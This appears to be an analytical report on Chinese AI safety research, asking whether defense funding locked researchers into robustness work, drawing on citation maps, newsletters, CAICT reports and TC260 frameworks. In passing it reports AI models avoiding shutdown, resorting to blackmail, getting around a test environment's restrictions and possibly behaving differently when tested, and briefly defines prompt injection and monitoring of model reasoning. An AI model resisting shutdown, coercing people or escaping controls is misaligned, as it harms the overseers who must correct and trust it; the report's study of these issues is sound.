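CSET's Map of Science, which groups research papers into clusters by how they cite one another, shows a similar pattern. An informal search turned up eight AI safety clusters in which more than 10 percent of the papers had authors at Chinese institutions. These included three on adversarial robustness and backdoors, one on explaining models' decisions, one on safe reinforcement learning, and a borderline case on autonomous driving. The Chinese share was below 10 percent in 11 other safety clusters, including mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a network, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions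 in text that a language model will read.

The search only roughly supports the claim of an early focus on robustness. Clusters differ in size, so three of the eight clusters could contain far more or far less than three-eighths of the papers. Prompt injection is a kind of attack, so China's early strength didn't cover every kind of attack research. The cluster on safe reinforcement learning includes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a well-known early paper on alignment, so Chinese researchers weren't absent from that area.

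The research had broadened by 2024, when alignment was the most common topic among the frontier safety papers that Concordia AI collected. Some alignment work had moved beyond training chatbots on human ratings to aligning multiple AI systems that interact. Researchers who tested models were paying more attention to frontier risks such as power-seeking, not only to toxic, biased or forbidden content.

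Papers from 2025 and 2026 cover an even wider range. Late in 2025, AI Safety in China highlighted Chinese work on safe protein models and on the risk that AI agents will copy themselves. Its next issue covered PACEbench, a test of hacking ability from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The seven frontier models tested could exploit some single vulnerabilities but did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past real defenses such as web application firewalls. PACEbench is still research on attacks, but the AI system is the attacker rather than the target. The same issue mentions a paper on deception by AI systems, led by Peking University, which is much closer to the center of alignment.

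*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 2026 issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, included papers on agent security and mechanistic interpretability. The latter was one of the topics where the map had shown few Chinese researchers. The newsletter selects papers for readers who follow frontier safety, so we can't infer from it what proportion of Chinese researchers work on each topic. Researchers were also still publishing new attacks on image classifiers in 2026.

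A field's focus can shift because newcomers choose different topics, even if the existing researchers keep theirs. If 100 researchers all study attacks on image classifiers and 200 newcomers start work on language models, the share working on the original topic falls from 100 to 33 percent. Chinese frontier safety research as a whole has clearly not stayed fixed on attacks and perception, but some of the groups that began there may have, and those are the groups that matter for lock-in.

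### What makes leaving costly

The study of American biomedical grants suggests that changing topic is hard in general. For defense money in particular to lock researchers in, it must add a difficulty of its own, and secrecy is the most likely one. A researcher can't show a new employer a paper that the military has kept secret, or take classified images of vehicles to another laboratory.

Another risk is that groups come to depend on repeat grants. In the US Air Force study, awards on prescribed topics did little for a company except perhaps help it win more awards from the same program. SASTIND's grants last two to three years, so a group can leave between projects without breaking a contract, but this helps little if the only new funding available is another grant of the same kind.

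Neither obstacle to leaving seems to have been large for the Tsinghua group, which published its defense-funded work and had several civilian funders. Both could be large for a group that depends on one secret project, especially in China, where AI safety has little independent funding. Such a group would also publish little, so people who study published papers would rarely notice it. The public record therefore probably makes leaving look easier than it is.

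### The balance between misuse and loss of control

Concordia AI reported in AI Safety in China in May 2026 that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Someone could cite this as evidence of lock-in because, at first sight, it is the pattern we would expect from a field full of people who know how to stop attackers.

Concordia AI's approach to measuring risk makes that reading doubtful. Its platform covers models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. It tracks cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The first report, on the third quarter of 2025, used honesty as a proxy for loss of control. That is a reasonable early measure because a dishonest model is hard to supervise, but a model could answer honestly in a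 test and still resist correction.

Chinese defense grants can't explain why loss-of-control safety stagnated in a group of models that includes the leading American ones. Western evaluators have reported similar problems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, describes two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of harmful request, getting past one model's safeguards took experts 40 times as much effort as getting past the other's. Over the same period, some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control improved.

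The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies on several areas of safety. The industry's weakest area was "existential safety", which concerns catastrophes such as loss of control. No company scored higher than C− in this area, and most scored D or lower.

Comparing Chinese and American models would be more useful. If an excess of robustness specialists held China back, the gap between misuse safeguards and loss-of-control safety should be wider in Chinese models. Even that wouldn't isolate the effect of defense money, because staff, customers and regulators also influence the companies that train the models.

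CAICT provides a different kind of evidence. In a 58-page report of November 2025, it ranked AI risks by how severe they would be, how likely they are and how mature the relevant technology is. AI Safety in China summarizes the ranking as follows:

| Priority | CAICT's reasoning or example |
|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely risks that already appear in current systems |
| Medium | Chatbots that leak data in certain industries, which is likely but less severe |
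| Medium-low | Loss of control over, or self-awareness in, AI with general human-like abilities, which would be very severe but is unlikely soon |
| Low | Risks from applications still at an early stage, or with limited effects |

The ranking depends heavily on how much weight near-term likelihood gets. If a planner multiplied severity by likelihood, a disaster 1,000 times as bad as a data leak but one-hundredth as likely would be 10 times as important. CAICT evidently weighed the risks differently, although it also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

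CAICT is a civilian body, and its ranking of governance priorities doesn't show how large a topic's research budget is or what defense grants support. Less than three months later, CAICT also added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. The first results it released in 2026 covered AI agents that run on personal devices. AI Safety in China reports that these agents rarely produced harmful content but that many didn't reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

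CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Blue Book*, published in January 2026, shows that the think tank was following alignment research closely. It describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 avoided being shut down in 7 out of 100 trials, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84 percent of the time. It recommends tests that hide from a model whether it is in training or in use, and monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Chinese policy experts knew about the problem, although American and British organizations had done most of this research.

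### Other explanations for the same focus

The simplest explanation for both the early concentration on robustness and the later spread to other topics is that Chinese researchers joined an international field whose problems others had already chosen. American and European groups created most of the standard attacks, image collections and tests, and they also spent years on image classifiers before many of their members turned to chatbots. The clusters on the Map of Science are international too, so if 20 percent of the papers in a cluster have Chinese authors, most of the work was done elsewhere.

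This explains why robustness was popular in China, but not why Chinese researchers were better represented in robustness than in mechanistic interpretability. Publication incentives and cost may account for part of the difference. A standard robustness test lets a student show an improvement as a single number, which makes a paper easier to write and review. Small image classifiers are also far cheaper to experiment on than large language models. Nobody appears to have measured how strongly these incentives affect Chinese researchers, but they would affect a poorly funded university group in any country.

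Limited access to strong models is another plausible cause. Researchers can attack a chatbot through its website, but they need its weights to study what happens inside it. The spread to new topics fits this explanation well, because it came as Chinese companies began releasing powerful models that anyone could download. This explanation is incomplete, though, since small language models with public weights had existed for years.

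Chinese models now also show some of the behavior that worries alignment researchers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment. Chinese researchers can therefore study such behavior in domestic models.

Regulation also creates demand for research on attacks and robustness, because a company that must keep its chatbot from discussing forbidden subjects needs safeguards that users can't easily get around. CAICT found that foreign safety tests tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

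CAICT's own tests illustrate this. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and found that 6 percent of it touched on sensitive categories. The testers called this a "new type of content security risk", ChinAI reports. An alignment researcher might look in the same reasoning for signs of deception. CAICT also found that the rate of harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model tripled when testers tried to manipulate the model.

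Content control can explain attacks on chatbots but not vehicle camouflage or attacks on radar images, which defense demand explains better. The grants don't clearly show that demand, though, because both papers on radar images discussed earlier list only civilian funders. A researcher might choose a military topic in the hope of a later contract, or because a public data set was available. Defense agencies could then influence the agenda without paying for the paper, but that is different from their money locking it in.

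A direct test would compare groups that had defense money with similar groups that didn't, before and after strong language models became available. Let $D$ be the share of papers on attacks and perception among defense-funded groups and $C$ the share among civilian-funded groups. The difference that might be due to defense money is

$$(C_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{after}}) - (D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}})$$

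If the share fell from 90 to 50 percent in the civilian groups but only from 90 to 70 percent in the defense-funded ones, the difference between the declines would be 20 percentage points. Cheap experiments, publication incentives and better access to models would affect both kinds of group, so their effects would mostly cancel out. The comparison could still be misleading if defense agencies chose groups that were more committed to perception from the start.

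No one seems to have run this test. Defense money may have caused the early focus, but without the test that claim is unsupported, and the other explanations together could account for most of what we observe.

### Official concern about loss of control

China has given loss of control more official attention each year, which would be unlikely if the country were locked into attacks and perception. In September 2024 TC260, which works under the internet regulator, published its first safety framework. According to the framework, future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added a principle of preventing loss of control and the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, according to The Straits Times.

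TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on September 14, 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. In the preface, the committee writes that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and warns that people may fail to foresee or control how fast and in what direction it develops. The framework keeps the principle on loss of control and has a separate appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. It also calls innovation the first priority, so TC260 isn't proposing to slow development.

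The official Xinhua news agency's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names only civilian drafters of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, including a national cyberspace research institute and a technical center of the internet regulator. It mentions other research institutes and companies but doesn't name them.

The concern extends beyond TC260. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Two months earlier, the internet regulator and other agencies had told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, carried an article on an intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve itself faster and faster. Such speeches and articles make it safer for a Chinese researcher to propose work on the subject.

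Official concern doesn't necessarily create research jobs. Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, says in an interview that the new framework isn't mandatory, although regulators can use it as a yardstick and companies may follow it to win customers' trust (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

Practical standards have also changed more slowly than statements of principle. More than a year after the first framework raised the possibility of AI seeking power, AI Safety in China noted that new guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. In 2026 a major standards body identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards in a 90-page report on agents, which suggests the detailed work is catching up.

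These documents are good evidence that Chinese AI safety policy as a whole isn't confined to a narrow agenda. They are much weaker evidence about defense-funded laboratories, because a civilian framework doesn't change the terms of a military grant. But if civilian agencies back the documents with money, researchers could find it easier to leave those laboratories.

### Can military users lower the standard of safety?

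Military influence could also do harm by changing what counts as safe, even if researchers remain free to choose their topics. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make this kind of argument about the United States in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They are researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

Their argument starts with nuclear engineering. During the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr developed ways to decide how much risk from a technology the public should accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. He thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risk and let society decide how much of it to accept.

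Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has gone through this process for AI. Instead, AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have set their own standards, which they justify by an arms race with China and by speculative existential risks. They have also loosened the meaning of established engineering terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming". This lets a military adopt AI systems that older standards would have ruled out. Since military and civilian safety standards influence each other, the damage could spread to civilian systems.

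Robustness research is open to a similar criticism. DARPA's two scores for GARD's defenses were useful measures of progress, but neither set a limit on how often a system may fail before it is too dangerous to use. A defense that raises accuracy under attack from 30 to 50 percent is a clear technical success, but a targeting system that relied on it would still be wrong half the time when attacked. If the buyer alone decides what is good enough, a system may be called robust just because it has improved.

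The argument only partly applies to China. Khlaaf and Myers West mainly blame technology companies and safety organizations, not military users, and they describe American lobbying and politics. They do cite Starr's view that autocratic governments and military organizations care more about preserving the regime than about risks to individuals, which would make the danger greater in China. But they present no evidence about how the PLA sets safety standards. They also object that AI researchers have confused safety with alignment, so moving robustness researchers into alignment wouldn't address their concern.

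One counterargument is that armed forces have their own reasons to want AI they can control. A drone that ignores an order to return is useless to its commander and may start an unwanted conflict. According to AI Safety in China, China's November 2025 arms control white paper calls for weapons to stay under human control and for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications". It also calls for quality control and ways to respond to risks. In September 2026, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments to be cautious with military AI so as to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

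Military ideas have already influenced how some Chinese experts define loss of control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security think tank CISS, states that Chinese writing had no established definition of the term for AI. It starts from the meaning of "control", citing a text on command and control technology. On that account, control requires a clear and accurate assessment of a system and the ability to correct what it is doing. People can lose control because the system no longer follows their rules or wishes, or because they can no longer operate and manage it, and an alignment researcher would recognize both problems.

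The reply shows that military and alignment interests overlap, but not that the Chinese military funds research where they overlap. A white paper addressed partly to foreign governments is weak evidence of what defense agencies fund. The overlap is also incomplete. A commander needs a weapon to obey orders within a fairly narrow task, and engineers can test many of the situations it will face. A general-purpose model may face situations that no one has tested and may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers could become very good at keeping drones under command and still know little about these problems.
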